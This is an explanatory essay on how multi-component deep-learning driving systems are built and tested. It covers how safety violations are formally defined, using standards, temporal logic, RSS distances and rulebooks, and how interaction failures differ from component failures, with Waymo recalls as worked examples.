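# Safety violations in systems of several deep learning components: how to define them, and how component interactions cause them

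## How a chain of learned components drives a vehicle

An automated driving system consists of the software, sensors and computers that steer, accelerate and brake a vehicle without a human driver. Most such systems are chains of separate programs. One program finds the objects around the car, another forecasts where they will move, another plans a path between them, and another turns the path into steering and braking. Several of these programs are usually deep neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on many examples and not from rules that an engineer wrote. Anyone judging whether the car is safe needs to know how good each program is and whether the programs together can produce a safety violation, meaning behaviour of the whole vehicle that breaks a stated safety requirement.

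Each part of the chain with its own input and output is a component. The interface between two components consists of the data one passes to the other and the assumptions built into the other about that data, such as that a distance is in metres or that a position is at most a tenth of a second old. According to *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026), this modular arrangement still predominates in current driving systems, with AI taking over more and more of the modules. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) gives the usual reasons for it: separate teams can develop separate parts, engineers can replace one algorithm without rebuilding the rest, and faults are easier to locate. The main alternative, a single network that maps sensor data straight to driving commands, has its own difficulties, as do software agents built on language models.

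### From the sensors to the brakes

The chain starts with sensors. Cameras record colour and texture. Lidar, a laser scanner, measures the distance to many points around the car and outputs them as a "point cloud". Radar measures the distance and speed of objects and, as Kapse notes, keeps working in bad weather. Most systems also have a detailed map of the lanes and a localisation program that finds the car's position on it.

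The next step, object detection, is the part most likely to be a neural network. A detector takes one lidar sweep or one camera image and outputs a list of boxes, each with a position, a size, a class and a confidence score. Autoware's *Perception component design* documents an open-source system with twelve classes, including car, bicycle, pedestrian, animal and "unknown". Its default detector is a lidar network, CenterPoint. With the settings in Autoware's *Perception component reference implementation design*, the network covers a square extending 76.8 metres from the vehicle on each side and has a score threshold of 0.35. Kapse points out that detectors typically pass on only the box and the class label, which leaves out the surrounding scene. The box also doesn't record details such as whether a cyclist is looking over one shoulder.

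A detector of this kind processes each sweep separately, so its output contains no history. The tracker, which is conventional code rather than a trained network, adds that history. It moves each known object forward to the time of the new sweep, matches the new boxes to known objects, updates the matched objects, deletes stale ones and creates new ones for unmatched boxes. Autoware publishes each object's resulting identity number and estimated velocity ten times a second.

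Fusion, which combines the outputs of several sensors or models into one estimate, can happen at different points in the chain. Autoware does much of it inside the tracker, which accepts up to twelve streams of detections. Engineers use flags to set whether the tracker relies on each stream's sizes, classes, orientations and probabilities. One stream, made by grouping nearby lidar points into clusters, can start a new track, but the tracker does not rely on its sizes or orientations. Other designs fuse earlier, inside a network that processes images and point clouds together.

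Motion prediction forecasts where tracked objects will move. *MoDitector* (Wang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) defines the output as one trajectory per object, each a series of positions at successive time steps. The forecast usually extends several seconds ahead (*The Era of End-to-End Autonomy*, 2026). Autoware's default predictor extends each object's path along the lanes of the map and does not start if the map is missing, though users can switch to a trained model.

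The planner uses these forecasts, the map, the traffic-light states and the car's own position and speed to compute a trajectory, which specifies the car's planned position, speed and acceleration over time. In Autoware's *Planning component design*, the trajectory usually covers ten seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. The default planner follows hand-written rules for things such as crosswalks, stop lines and parked cars. A learned planner is optional, and a separate validation step checks the trajectory from either planner.

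Control is the least learned part of the chain. Autoware's *Control component design* uses two classical methods. Model predictive control predicts the car's motion a short way ahead and chooses the steering command that keeps it closest to the trajectory. A proportional-integral-derivative controller sets the speed by correcting for the current error, its running total and its rate of change. *A Survey on Deep Multi-Task Learning in Connected Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) lists the same two methods as the common choices for following a trajectory. The controller outputs a target steering angle and a target acceleration, which are not specific to any vehicle. An adapter then converts the acceleration into pedal positions using a lookup table for the particular vehicle.

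How much of the chain is learned varies considerably between systems. Autoware's *Autonomous driving stack architecture* describes the default system as a traditional robotics stack, with trained networks concentrated in perception. Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service, uses learned models much more widely. Its *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system in which learned models fuse the sensor data, predict other road users' behaviour and generate the car's trajectory, which a separate validation layer on the vehicle then checks. The components exchange both recognisable objects and embeddings, long lists of numbers whose meaning is learned in training rather than assigned by an engineer. The chain of boxes and trajectories is therefore a useful simplification for some of the cars now on the road.

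### One cyclist, three tenths of a second

Suppose a car is travelling along a city street at 10 metres per second (36 km/h). A cyclist ahead is riding in the same direction at 5 metres per second, close to the right-hand kerb, and has begun to drift left at 1 metre per second to pass a parked van. The car's lidar completes a sweep every tenth of a second. Except for the 0.35 threshold, the numbers that follow are invented but realistic. Distances ahead start at the front bumper, and distances to the right start at the car's centre line.

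| Time | Cyclist's true position | Detector's output | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 20.0 m ahead, 2.4 m right | 20.2 m ahead, 2.3 m right | 0.62 |
| 0.1 s | 19.5 m ahead, 2.3 m right | 19.6 m ahead, 2.3 m right | 0.41 |
| 0.2 s | 19.0 m ahead, 2.2 m right | 19.1 m ahead, 2.1 m right | 0.66 |

All three scores clear the threshold, so all three boxes reach the tracker. Had the middle score been 0.33, the detector would have sent the tracker no box for that sweep, and the tracker would have predicted the cyclist's position from the first box alone. The tracker uses the three boxes and the car's own speed to estimate that the cyclist is moving at 4.8 metres per second along the road and 0.9 metres per second to the left, both slightly below the true values.

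The motion predictor outputs two possible futures. The cyclist either stays by the kerb, with probability 0.3, or swings out round the van, with probability 0.7, and is in front of the car in about a second. The planner computes a trajectory for the more probable future. This trajectory slows the car from 10 to 5 metres per second and settles it about ten metres behind the cyclist. The controller commands a deceleration of 1.5 metres per second squared, and the adapter looks up the corresponding brake pedal position, say 12 percent. The brakes engage about 0.3 seconds after the first sweep.

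By then the chain has already started again with new sensor data, and the braking begins to alter that data. A tenth of a second after the brakes engage, the car is less than a centimetre behind where it would otherwise have been, but after two seconds of steady braking it is three metres behind. The cyclist takes up less of the camera image than if the car had kept its speed, and fewer laser points land on the bicycle. The next score, velocity estimate and braking command all depend on these altered measurements. The cyclist may also react, perhaps by pulling out sooner on hearing the car slow down. Engineers call a system a closed loop when its output changes its own later input.

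### Testing with the loop cut and with the loop closed

In an offline test, engineers run a component on recorded inputs and compare its outputs with the correct ones. Much of the literature calls this "open-loop" testing, because the component's outputs do not affect the inputs it receives next. *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?* (Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with networks that steer from camera images. A camera films the road while a person drives, and each frame is labeled with the driver's steering angle at that moment. The network then outputs an angle for each frame, and its score is the average difference between its angles and the driver's.

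The ground truth is the correct output in such a comparison. For a detector, it is normally a set of boxes that people have drawn on recorded images and point clouds. For a motion predictor, it is where each road user went next in the recording. For a planner, it is usually the path a human driver took, but a good driver might have braked behind the cyclist or moved over and passed with plenty of room. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) lists this as one reason offline scores for planners can mislead, because the metrics often penalise valid alternatives.

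In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it senses next, and testers check whether the vehicle hits anything, leaves its lane or runs a red light. Doing this on real streets is expensive, slow and often dangerous, so most closed-loop testing happens in simulation. A driving simulator models the road, the traffic, the physics of the car and the readings its sensors would produce. *Incorporating System-level Safety Requirements in Perception Models via Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Lane and colleagues, 2024) uses a widely adopted simulator called CARLA. In each cycle, the detector processes the current simulated image, and the control software computes a command from the detected objects. The simulator then applies that command, advances the world by a tenth of a second and produces the next image.

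Simulation also solves the labelling problem, because the program that places the cyclist in the scene has the cyclist's exact position. The true positions in the table above are exact in this way. Fan and colleagues calculated their safety scores from these true states, so their check of the car's clearance included any cyclist the detector missed.

How closely simulations resemble real streets remains a concern. Ul Haq and colleagues first checked whether simulated images could replace real ones for testing their steering networks, and concluded that they could. Simulators have improved a lot since then. Waymo (2026) described a generative model that produces camera and lidar data for events too rare to record in quantity, such as a tornado or an elephant in the road.

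Tests also differ in how the other road users behave. *Do Open-Loop Metrics Predict Closed-Loop Driving?* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) compares two standard benchmarks for planners. NAVSIM scores a single four-second trajectory while the other traffic moves exactly as recorded. In Bench2Drive, the car drives 220 short routes in CARLA, step by step, among simulated road users that respond to it. *DriveE2E* (2025) falls between these designs. It generates new sensor data as the car moves, which closes the loop for the car, but the surrounding traffic follows recorded paths, so a cyclist will never swerve to avoid the car. Simulated traffic that does react may behave unrealistically.

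Teams still routinely use offline tests because they are much faster. According to Wang and colleagues, a closed-loop evaluation in CARLA takes hours per model and its results vary from run to run, whereas an offline evaluation is orders of magnitude faster and almost perfectly repeatable. An offline test also lets a team check its own component before the rest of the car exists. Teams commonly test each network offline right after training and in closed loop later.

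A car can drive unsafely even when each of its components meets its own target. Suppose a detector finds 97 of every 100 labelled cyclists, a motion predictor's forecasts are off by half a metre on average, a planner keeps a metre and a half from every object in its test inputs, and a controller holds the car within ten centimetres of any trajectory. A car that combines all four may still pass within forty centimetres of a cyclist. Ul Haq and colleagues found a similar mismatch between offline and closed-loop results in three networks that each steered a car alone. Across more than 700 scenarios and about 350 hours of simulation, closed-loop runs exposed many safety violations that had produced no large error in the offline test.

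## Writing down what counts as a safety violation

Whether a car has committed a safety violation depends on what it was required to do. Suppose it passes a cyclist with forty centimetres to spare. If it is only required to avoid hitting anyone, the pass is acceptable. If it must leave a metre and a half, as German traffic law requires in towns, the pass is a safety violation. Testers therefore need to write down the requirement before the test, precisely enough that two people with the same recording reach the same verdict.

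### From a harm to a checkable requirement

Engineers usually work backwards from the harm. *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues, 2026) describes one widely adopted method, Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT. The analyst models the sensors, controllers, actuators, people and surroundings, looks for unsafe control actions, and derives constraints the system must obey.

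The harm is an injury to the cyclist. The hazard is a car alongside a bicycle with too little room between them. This does no damage by itself, but a gust of wind or a pothole can turn it into a collision. The analyst turns the hazard into a requirement by restating it as a condition that a tester can measure from outside the car. While the car overtakes, the gap between its side and the nearest part of the bicycle or rider must stay above a threshold. Because this condition doesn't refer to the detector or the planner, it still applies if the team replaces either of them.

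The analyst must then choose the threshold, say 1.5 metres, and the time window in which it applies. Overtaking might start when the car's front bumper draws level with the bicycle's back wheel and end when its rear bumper clears the front wheel. Without a window, the car would violate the requirement whenever a cyclist pulled up close beside it at a red light.

With that requirement in place, four terms that people often mix up come apart:

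| What happens | Component error | Hazard | Safety violation | Accident |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The detector misses the cyclist in one sweep, the tracker fills in, and the car slows down as it should | Yes | No | No | No |
| The car overtakes with 0.4 m to spare and the cyclist rides straight on | Possibly | Yes | Yes | No |
| The car overtakes with 0.4 m to spare and the cyclist swerves round a pothole into its side | Possibly | Yes | Yes | Yes |
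| The car waits behind the cyclist and an inattentive driver runs into it from behind | No | Debatable | No | Yes |

"Hazard" is the loosest of these terms, since almost any state of a car in traffic can lead to harm if the surroundings are bad enough. In practice, analysts count as hazards only the states that the system could reasonably avoid.

Risk estimates sometimes treat component errors as failures of the car. *Components and their failure rates in autonomous driving* (Richter, Puig Walz and colleagues, 2023) converts a pedestrian detector's 99.16 percent accuracy over 8,000 frames, or 267 seconds of video, into 0.114 failures an hour. The formula uses 99.16 percent as the chance that the detector gets through the whole 267 seconds without failing. If it is instead the share of frames that the detector got right, the detector was wrong in about 67 frames, or roughly 900 errors an hour.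 Neither figure is a rate of safety violations, because an error that lasts a thirtieth of a second may not change the car's path. Yet the paper's table puts the 0.114 next to a rate of real accidents involving cyclists, 0.73 per million hours.

### What the standards and US law cover

Three international documents divide up the safety of electronics and software in road vehicles, and they do so by cause.

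ISO 26262 covers functional safety, which Richter and colleagues define as the absence of unreasonable risk from hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical or electronic systems. A frozen camera and a software bug are examples of such malfunctions. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (S0, no injuries, to S3, life-threatening with survival uncertain), exposure (E1, very low probability, to E4, high) and controllability (C0, controllable in general, to C3, difficult or impossible to control). They then use a table to convert the three ratings into an Automotive Safety Integrity Level from A to D. The worst combination, S3 with E4 and C3, gives D, and each step down in exposure from there lowers the level by one letter. Many milder combinations get no level, only the label QM ("quality management"), which means that ordinary quality processes are enough.

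ISO 26262 does not cover a detector that works as designed but still misses a cyclist at dusk, which is the typical failure of a trained network. ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", addresses such failures. It covers hazards that come from insufficient performance or foreseeable misuse when nothing is broken.

Abbaspour and colleagues at Qualcomm analysed a driver-assistance feature that lets the driver take both hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If the perception software wrongly judges a road suitable, the feature switches on and the driver lets go while the car still needs steering. They rated this hazard QM under ISO 26262, reasoning that the driver remains responsible for the car. Under ISO 21448, they rated the same event S2 and C2, meaning severe injuries and only normal controllability, which obliges the team to assess the remaining risk. They conclude that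 a QM label doesn't show a learned component to be harmless. This seems right, and it matters more for a robotaxi, which has no driver to take over.

ISO/PAS 8800 covers AI in road vehicles and complements the other two. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, its guidance applies whenever a safety-critical component contains an AI model whose behaviour can be linked to the risk. It describes how to argue that such a model is safe enough, but does not list the things a car must never do.

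These documents all rely on the phrase "unreasonable risk" and none specifies a distance in metres, so somebody has to decide what is reasonable. Abbaspour and colleagues list several principles that teams use under ISO 21448. "Globally at least as good" means that the new system may carry no more risk than a competent human driver or the system it replaces, and "positive risk balance" means that the safety benefit must outweigh any new risks. Such principles apply to a whole fleet over a long period. Teams first break them down into targets for classes of scenario, and only then write requirements that a single run can pass or fail.

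American vehicle safety law focuses on how a vehicle performs more than on whether anything malfunctioned. Manufacturers must recall vehicles with a defect related to motor vehicle safety. The statute describes safety as protection against "unreasonable risk of accidents" arising from a vehicle's design, construction or performance, and against unreasonable risk of death or injury in an accident. In a 1975 case about General Motors truck wheels, a federal appeals court held that a vehicle has a defect if it has a significant number of failures in normal operation, meaning more than a trivial number.

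Software that does what its designers intended can therefore still be defective, even if nobody has been hurt. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo's filing with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the defect as a car that, on faster roads, "may slow but not stop" when it detects a lane that may be too flooded to cross. The legal test has no fixed numerical threshold. One unusual run rarely settles whether software is defective, and an engineer can't compute the answer from a recording.

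### A requirement as a formula

Signal temporal logic, which Oded Maler and Dejan Nickovic introduced in 2004, is a notation for conditions that a program can check against a recording. A signal is any quantity with a value at each moment, such as the clearance *c* between car and bicycle. The logic adds a few operators about time: "always" (written G), "eventually" (F) and "until" (U), each with an optional window. If the car overtakes between seconds 4 and 6 of a run, the cyclist requirement becomes

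$$G_{[4,6]}\,(c(t) \ge 1.5)$$

A program can then return pass or fail, as well as a robustness score, which measures how far the run was from the opposite verdict. A simple condition such as *c* ≥ 1.5 scores *c* − 1.5 at each moment. "Always" takes the lowest score in the window and "eventually" takes the highest. "A and B" takes the lower of the two scores, "A or B" takes the higher, and "not A" reverses the sign.

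Suppose the clearance at half-second intervals is 1.9, 1.6, 1.3, 1.7 and 2.0 metres. The margins are 0.4, 0.1, −0.2, 0.2 and 0.5. The run's score is the smallest margin, −0.2, so it failed by 0.2 metres. If it had scored +0.3, no measurement error smaller than 0.3 metres could have turned the pass into a failure. Knowing this tolerance is useful for recordings from real roads, where the tester's distance measurements are uncertain.

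The score has weaknesses. When a formula joins a distance and a speed with "and", the program takes the lower of a number in metres and a number in metres per second, so the result depends on the units unless someone rescales the numbers. And because "always" keeps only the value at the worst moment, the score doesn't show how long a violation lasted.

A rulebook is a set of rules ranked by priority. Each rule gives a whole run a number for how badly the run broke it, with zero for full compliance. Fan and colleagues trained a detector against four such rules, without the priorities: avoid collisions, keep clear of obstacles, don't brake needlessly, and keep making progress. They scored each rule by summing its violations at every tenth of a second, so longer violations add more to the score.

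Adding up the shortfall below 1.5 metres at each time step can rank two overtakes differently from the robustness score. If one car stays at 1.4 metres for ten seconds, it has 100 steps with a shortfall of 0.1, a total of 10. If another comes within 0.5 metres for half a second, it has 5 steps with a shortfall of 1.0, a total of 5. The sum makes the first overtake twice as bad as the second, but the robustness scores are −0.1 and −1.0, which reverses the order. Most cyclists would agree with the robustness ranking here, though the sum is the better measure for a car that tailgates for an hour.

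### The safe following distance, worked through

The best-known formula for a threshold comes from Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, a set of rules that the driver-assistance company Mobileye published in 2017. For one car behind another, it assumes a bad case. The lead car brakes as hard as it can. The following car keeps accelerating for its whole response time and only then brakes, and not very hard. The required gap is the distance the following car needs to stop, less the distance the lead car needs:

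$$d_{\min} = v_r\rho + \tfrac{1}{2}a\rho^2 + \frac{(v_r + a\rho)^2}{2b} - \frac{v_f^2}{2B}$$

Here *v_r* and *v_f* are the speeds of the rear and front cars, *ρ* is the response time, *a* is the rear car's acceleration during that time, and *b* and *B* are the braking rates of the rear and front cars. If the result is negative, the required gap is zero.

Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h). The rear car accelerates at 3 m/s² during its response time of 0.5 s, then brakes at 4 m/s², while the front car brakes at 8 m/s². During the response time, the rear car covers 10 metres at its initial speed and another 0.4 metres from accelerating, and reaches 21.5 m/s. It then takes 57.8 metres to brake, for a total of 68.2 metres. The front car stops in 25 metres, so the required gap is 43.2 metres.

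A car that follows at 40 metres breaks this rule, with a robustness score of −3.2 metres. Under a rule that forbids only collisions, the same moment would score +40 metres. In the case the formula assumes, the rear car would hit the stopped front car at about 5 m/s. But 40 metres at 20 m/s is the two-second gap that driving instructors teach. If the rear car held its speed during the response time and then braked at 8 m/s², as the front car does, it would stop with 30 metres to spare.

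The required gap therefore depends heavily on the parameters. If the rear car brakes at 6 m/s² instead of 4, the gap drops to 24 metres. If the response time is a full second, it rises to 63. A count of safe-distance violations means little without the parameters used to calculate it.

The time window also matters. Suppose another car cuts in 30 metres ahead at the same 20 m/s. The following car is now 13 metres short of the required gap through no fault of its own, and a rule that requires the gap at all times would immediately count this as a violation. Mobileye's rules instead require a proper response from that point on, which is why "responsibility" is in the name. A simple version allows three seconds to restore the gap. If the following car waits half a second and then brakes gently at 1 m/s² for two seconds, it slows to 18 m/s and the gap grows to 32 metres. The required gap at that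 speed is 31.9 metres, so the car narrowly satisfies the rule.

### What each kind of requirement misses

Time to collision, the other common measure of closeness in traffic, is the gap divided by the speed at which the gap is shrinking. Testers often set a threshold of a second or two. The time to collision for the two cars at 20 m/s is infinite because the gap isn't shrinking, and it would still be infinite if the cars were five metres apart.

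| Requirement | What it misses | What it wrongly flags |
|---|---|---|
| No collisions | Near misses, tailgating, driving through a closed lane | Collisions the car did not cause or could not avoid |
| Minimum time to collision | Tailgating at matched speeds, passing too close at the side | Closing on a car that is about to turn off the road |
| Safe following distance | Dangers with no vehicle ahead, such as a flooded road | Ordinary gaps, if the assumed braking is too pessimistic |
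| Traffic law | Driving that is legal but reckless in the circumstances | Crossing a solid line to get round a fallen tree |
| Ranked rulebook | Anything its writers left out or ranked too low | Runs in which every available option broke some rule |

A rule that forbids collisions has two advantages over the other rules. It has no parameters to argue about, and an outsider can check whether it was broken. But collisions are rare, so a team can drive for a long time and learn almost nothing, without knowing how often it avoided a collision only by luck.

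Much of traffic law is hard to turn into formal safety requirements. Speed limits are easy to write as formulas, but the dangerous cases tend to fall under vaguer duties, such as the duty to drive with reasonable care.

A car that never leaves its parking space meets every requirement in the table except, perhaps, the rulebook. This is why Fan and colleagues' list includes rules on progress and needless braking. They aren't strictly safety requirements, but without them a system can do well on a test by standing still.

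### Violations without a collision

On 19 November 2026 Waymo filed two recalls with NHTSA, one of which concerned closed freeway lanes. According to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that recall covered 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole driverless fleet. The recall documents list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions or injuries.

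Under a rule against collisions, none of the eleven cases would have counted as a violation. The same is true of a time-to-collision rule, unless a car closed quickly on a cone or a truck. The cars broke a requirement about where they may drive, which protects road workers who stand in closed lanes because they expect no traffic there. California's Department of Motor Vehicles reasoned similarly when it barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, citing repeated entries into active construction zones where people and equipment were present. Waymo says its cars have 95 percent fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but that figure is a fleet average, and a fleet can do well on average while its cars keep breaking one requirement.

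The second recall, over police hand signals, did follow a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that a Waymo car had followed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily blocked the officer. Waymo declared a broader defect than that one event. According to 界面新闻's *Waymo在美召回4488辆自动驾驶汽车，因车辆可能无法遵守交警手势停车* (2026), a Chinese news report on NHTSA's notice, the cars may not stay stopped after stopping for an officer's signal, and a car that then enters the junction without permission is more likely to crash. The notice covers 4,488 vehicles with software older than the 17 September update.

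This defect shows how easily a sensible requirement can go wrong over time. Suppose a tester writes that the car must stop within three seconds of an officer's signal:

$$G\,(\text{signal} \rightarrow F_{[0,3]}\,\text{stopped})$$

A car that stops after two seconds and drives off after four passes. The requirement has to say that the car stops and then remains stopped until someone releases it:

$$G\,(\text{signal} \rightarrow F_{[0,3]}\,(\text{stopped}\ U\ \text{released}))$$

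The condition "released" must refer to what the officer did, not what the car could see. Otherwise, a passing bus that hides the officer would count as permission to go. Under the strict form of "until", a run that ends while the car is still waiting also counts as a violation, so testers use a weaker form for recordings that stop early. The school-bus recall in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) shows the same pattern of stopping correctly and then setting off too soon.

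NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025) describes a different kind of Waymo recall. It covered 1,212 vehicles and followed collisions with gates and chains. A requirement that the vehicle not collide with anything would have been enough to class these as violations.

### Collisions without a violation

Some collisions are unavoidable. Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van 8 metres ahead of a car travelling at 10 m/s. With a response time of half a second and braking of 8 m/s², the car travels 5 metres before it starts to brake and needs another 6.25 metres to stop. It hits the child at about 7 m/s, and no planner with the same response time and brakes could have stopped in time.

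Whether that excuses the car depends on when the requirement starts to apply. If it applies only from the moment the child appears, the collision was unavoidable. If it also covers the approach to a row of parked vans on a street with children about, the car was already going too fast, since at 8 m/s it would have stopped in exactly 8 metres. A tester who discards every collision that was unavoidable at the last second will discard many that the car could have avoided five seconds earlier.

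UN Regulation 157, which governs automated lane keeping, specifies when the system must avoid hitting a car that cuts in. The requirement applies if the other car's sideways movement was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before it entered the lane, and the time to collision at the moment of entry exceeds the difference in speed divided by 12 m/s², plus 0.35 seconds. For a car that cuts in 10 m/s slower, this limit is about 1.2 seconds. The regulation does not require the system to avoid collisions from closer cut-ins. The numbers are open to dispute, but a tester can apply them to any recording without deciding who was to blame.

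Records of real cases rarely include the measurements needed to identify a violation. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), the form that opened a federal investigation in January 2026, records that a Waymo car struck a child near a school and lists one crash and one injury. Those entries establish that there was an accident, but to determine whether there was a violation, an investigator would also need the car's speed, the point at which the child became visible, and a judgment about how fast a careful driver would go outside a school.

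Simulation adds collisions that are nobody's fault. In some of the simulators described earlier, the surrounding traffic follows recorded paths, so a car that brakes sooner than the original driver did may be hit from behind by a vehicle that cannot slow down in response. A test program that counts every contact will report this as a safety violation. But a program that excuses every rear-end collision will also excuse one caused by a car that brakes hard for a shadow.

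Fan and colleagues dealt with the problem by assuming that their controller would break no rule if it were given the true positions of everything around it. Under that assumption, every violation in their simulations comes from perception, which is convenient for training a detector. The assumption can't be strictly true when the simulator's autopilot drives the other vehicles, since one of those could hit a car that perceives everything perfectly. Testers should review a sample of the reported violations by hand to see how often this happens before quoting a total.

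Testers can remove part of the ambiguity by having the system under test drive every vehicle in the simulation. A collision between two vehicles then can't be blamed on another driver, because the same software was driving both. Collisions with pedestrians and cyclists still need a separate rule.

### When rules conflict

When a police officer waves a car through a red light, the car must break either the rule about lights or the rule about officers. The law clearly gives the officer's signal precedence. Hogan's *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With* describes harder cases, in which the person waving may not be an officer, or the diversion may lead onto a highway where the car isn't allowed to drive.

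A ranked rulebook settles such conflicts in advance. The better of two possible runs is the one that does better on the highest-ranked rule where they differ. For example, a car may need to get past a broken-down van and a cyclist beside it in a narrow street with a solid line down the middle. The rules, from the top, are to avoid collisions, to leave cyclists 1.5 metres, to stay on one's own side of the line, and to keep moving. Squeezing past the cyclist breaks the second rule, while crossing the line on an empty road breaks only the third, so crossing is better than squeezing past.

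Waiting behind the van breaks only the fourth rule, so the same ranking makes it better still, however long it lasts, which is unreasonable. Under a strict ranking, no delay justifies even a small breach of a higher rule. A team can make the ranking less strict by allowing minor breaches of a rule or by giving two rules equal rank, but then it has to defend those choices too.

A ranking by itself also doesn't determine which runs count as violations, because it only puts them in order. One workable convention is to count a run as a violation if the car had a better one available. This treats unavoidable collisions and forced choices the same way, but it requires working out what else the car could have done.

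Waymo has reported a conflict of this sort on real roads. An earlier recall, in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), covered 3,871 vehicles that could drive at speed into freeway construction zones. Waymo listed six cases in Phoenix in April, in which vehicles drove past ramp closure signs, and seven in the San Francisco Bay Area on 18 May, in which they drove between cones that closed the lane. According to the filing, the system wrongly prioritised avoiding other freeway hazards over staying out of the zone, "and/or" failed to recognise the zone. The new software recognises the zones better and ranks them higher relative to other hazards.

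That "and/or" covers two different faults. The car may have failed to recognise the cones, which is a perception problem, or it may have recognised them and driven between them to avoid something else, which is a poor decision based on correct information. Both are the same violation of the requirement, because in each case the car ended up at speed among the road works.

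## Telling an interaction failure from a component failure

In a component failure, one component breaks its own specification, and that explains the violation. Waymo's case fits this description whether the cars missed the cones or gave them too low a priority, because either way one part of the software is responsible. An interaction failure comes from how the components combine. Each component does what its developers intended, or comes close, and no component's behaviour alone explains the violation. The distinction matters for repair because a better detector may do nothing to prevent the next interaction failure.

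### Errors without violations, and violations without errors

A component error is a wrong output, regardless of what the car does next. Errors and violations can each occur without the other, which gives four cases. In these examples, a car overtakes a cyclist and must leave the cyclist 1.5 metres of room.

| | No safety violation | Safety violation |
|---|---|---|
| No component error | The detector places the cyclist correctly and the car passes with 1.8 m to spare | The detector correctly reports the centre of the bicycle, the planner correctly keeps the car 1.5 m from that point, and the handlebar passes 1.2 m from the car |
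| Component error | The detector labels the cyclist a motorcyclist, and the planner leaves the same room for both | The detector loses the cyclist for three seconds and the car passes with 0.4 m to spare |

Components often make errors that don't cause safety violations. For example, a detector can misjudge the distance to a vehicle far ahead by several metres, and the car still has time to react as the estimates improve.

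A violation can also occur when no component makes an error. The handlebar in the example is 0.6 metres wide, so its end is 0.3 metres closer to the car than the point the detector reports. Both components work as documented, but the planner's developers assumed that the reported point was the bicycle's nearest edge. Even a perfect detector would therefore not widen the gap between the car and the bicycle.

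An error can occur in the same run as a violation without causing it. During that overtake, for example, the detector may also have mistaken a litter bin across the street for a pedestrian, which had nothing to do with the gap. To find out whether an error contributed to the violation, a tester can run a counterfactual test, which means correcting the error, rerunning the scenario with everything else unchanged, and checking whether the violation disappears.

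### A strict sense and a loose sense

People use "interaction failure" in two senses. In the strict sense, every component met its specification, but a safety violation still occurred. In the loose sense, some components failed to meet their specifications, but each error would have been tolerable alone.

Suppose a car must stop at least 1 metre behind a parked van, and its planner aims for 2 metres. The detector places the van 0.8 metres too far away, and the controller overshoots the planned stopping point by 0.7 metres. A tester can rerun the stop with either error corrected, or both:

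| Detector's error | Controller's error | Final gap | Violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 m | 0.7 m | 0.5 m | Yes |
| none | 0.7 m | 1.3 m | No |
| 0.8 m | none | 1.2 m | No |
| none | none | 2.0 m | No |

A tester who corrected only the detector or only the controller would blame whichever one they corrected. The tester needs all four runs to see that the violation occurs only when both errors are present.

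If the specifications allow each component an error of up to 1 metre, both components met them, and this is an interaction failure in the strict sense. It is one only in the loose sense if the specifications allow half a metre, because both components then broke them, even though the car behaved the same way. If the detector had instead been wrong by 1.3 metres, the car would have stopped 0.7 metres from the van even with a perfect controller, and this would be a component failure under either specification.

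There is a similar division in the literature on accidents. Charles Perrow, who studied the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, described "system accidents" in which independent failures combine in ways that nobody foresaw. Because the parts are tightly linked, the effects spread before operators can understand them. This is close to the loose sense. In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) object that accidents can also come from components that have not failed, which is the strict sense.

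The strict sense is awkward for trained networks. A detector that must find 97 of every 100 cyclists can miss one completely and still meet its specification. If that miss leads to a collision, the strict sense makes the collision an interaction failure, although the miss plainly explains it. To avoid this, the specification needs a clause that a single run can break, such as never losing a cyclist within 30 metres for more than half a second. Many networks have no specification at all, and *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) gives this as the reason systems that rely on them are hard to analyse.

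### Leveson's argument that safety belongs to the whole

Nancy Leveson has made the best-known case for the strict sense. *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) defines a failure as a component's inability to perform its intended function, as its requirements define it. The book distinguishes "component failure accidents", which include those with several failures or a cascade of them, from "component interaction accidents", in which there may be no failure. Under these definitions, the two errors in the van example would count as a component failure accident if both components violated their specifications.

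The main example in the *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) is the Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft lost in 1999 even though its legs and software both met their requirements. Sensors on the legs were supposed to detect the touchdown so that the software could shut down the descent engines. When the legs unfolded during the descent, the sensors produced false signals, as expected. The software engineers had been told that such signals would mean the spacecraft had landed, so the software shut down the engines. According to the book, the spacecraft was still 40 metres above the surface, and the software was not supposed to be running yet, but its engineers had started it early to even out the load on the processor.

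Leveson and Thomas also explain why engineers expect to be able to judge a system part by part. This works for some properties, such as the weight of a machine, which is the sum of the weights of its pieces. The method requires that the parts behave the same way alone as they do together, that there is no feedback between them, and that their interactions can be studied two at a time. A driving system is a closed loop, so it always has feedback. Safety is then an "emergent" property, one that arises from the relations between the parts. *System safety engineering* (2014) quotes Leveson's book on this point: "Safety is a system property, not a component property".

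It also follows that reliability and safety are different. If a driver brakes too late and hits the car in front, the brakes have not failed, since nobody designed them to stop the car in that distance. A system with unreliable parts can still be safe if its designers make sure every breakdown leaves it in a harmless state.

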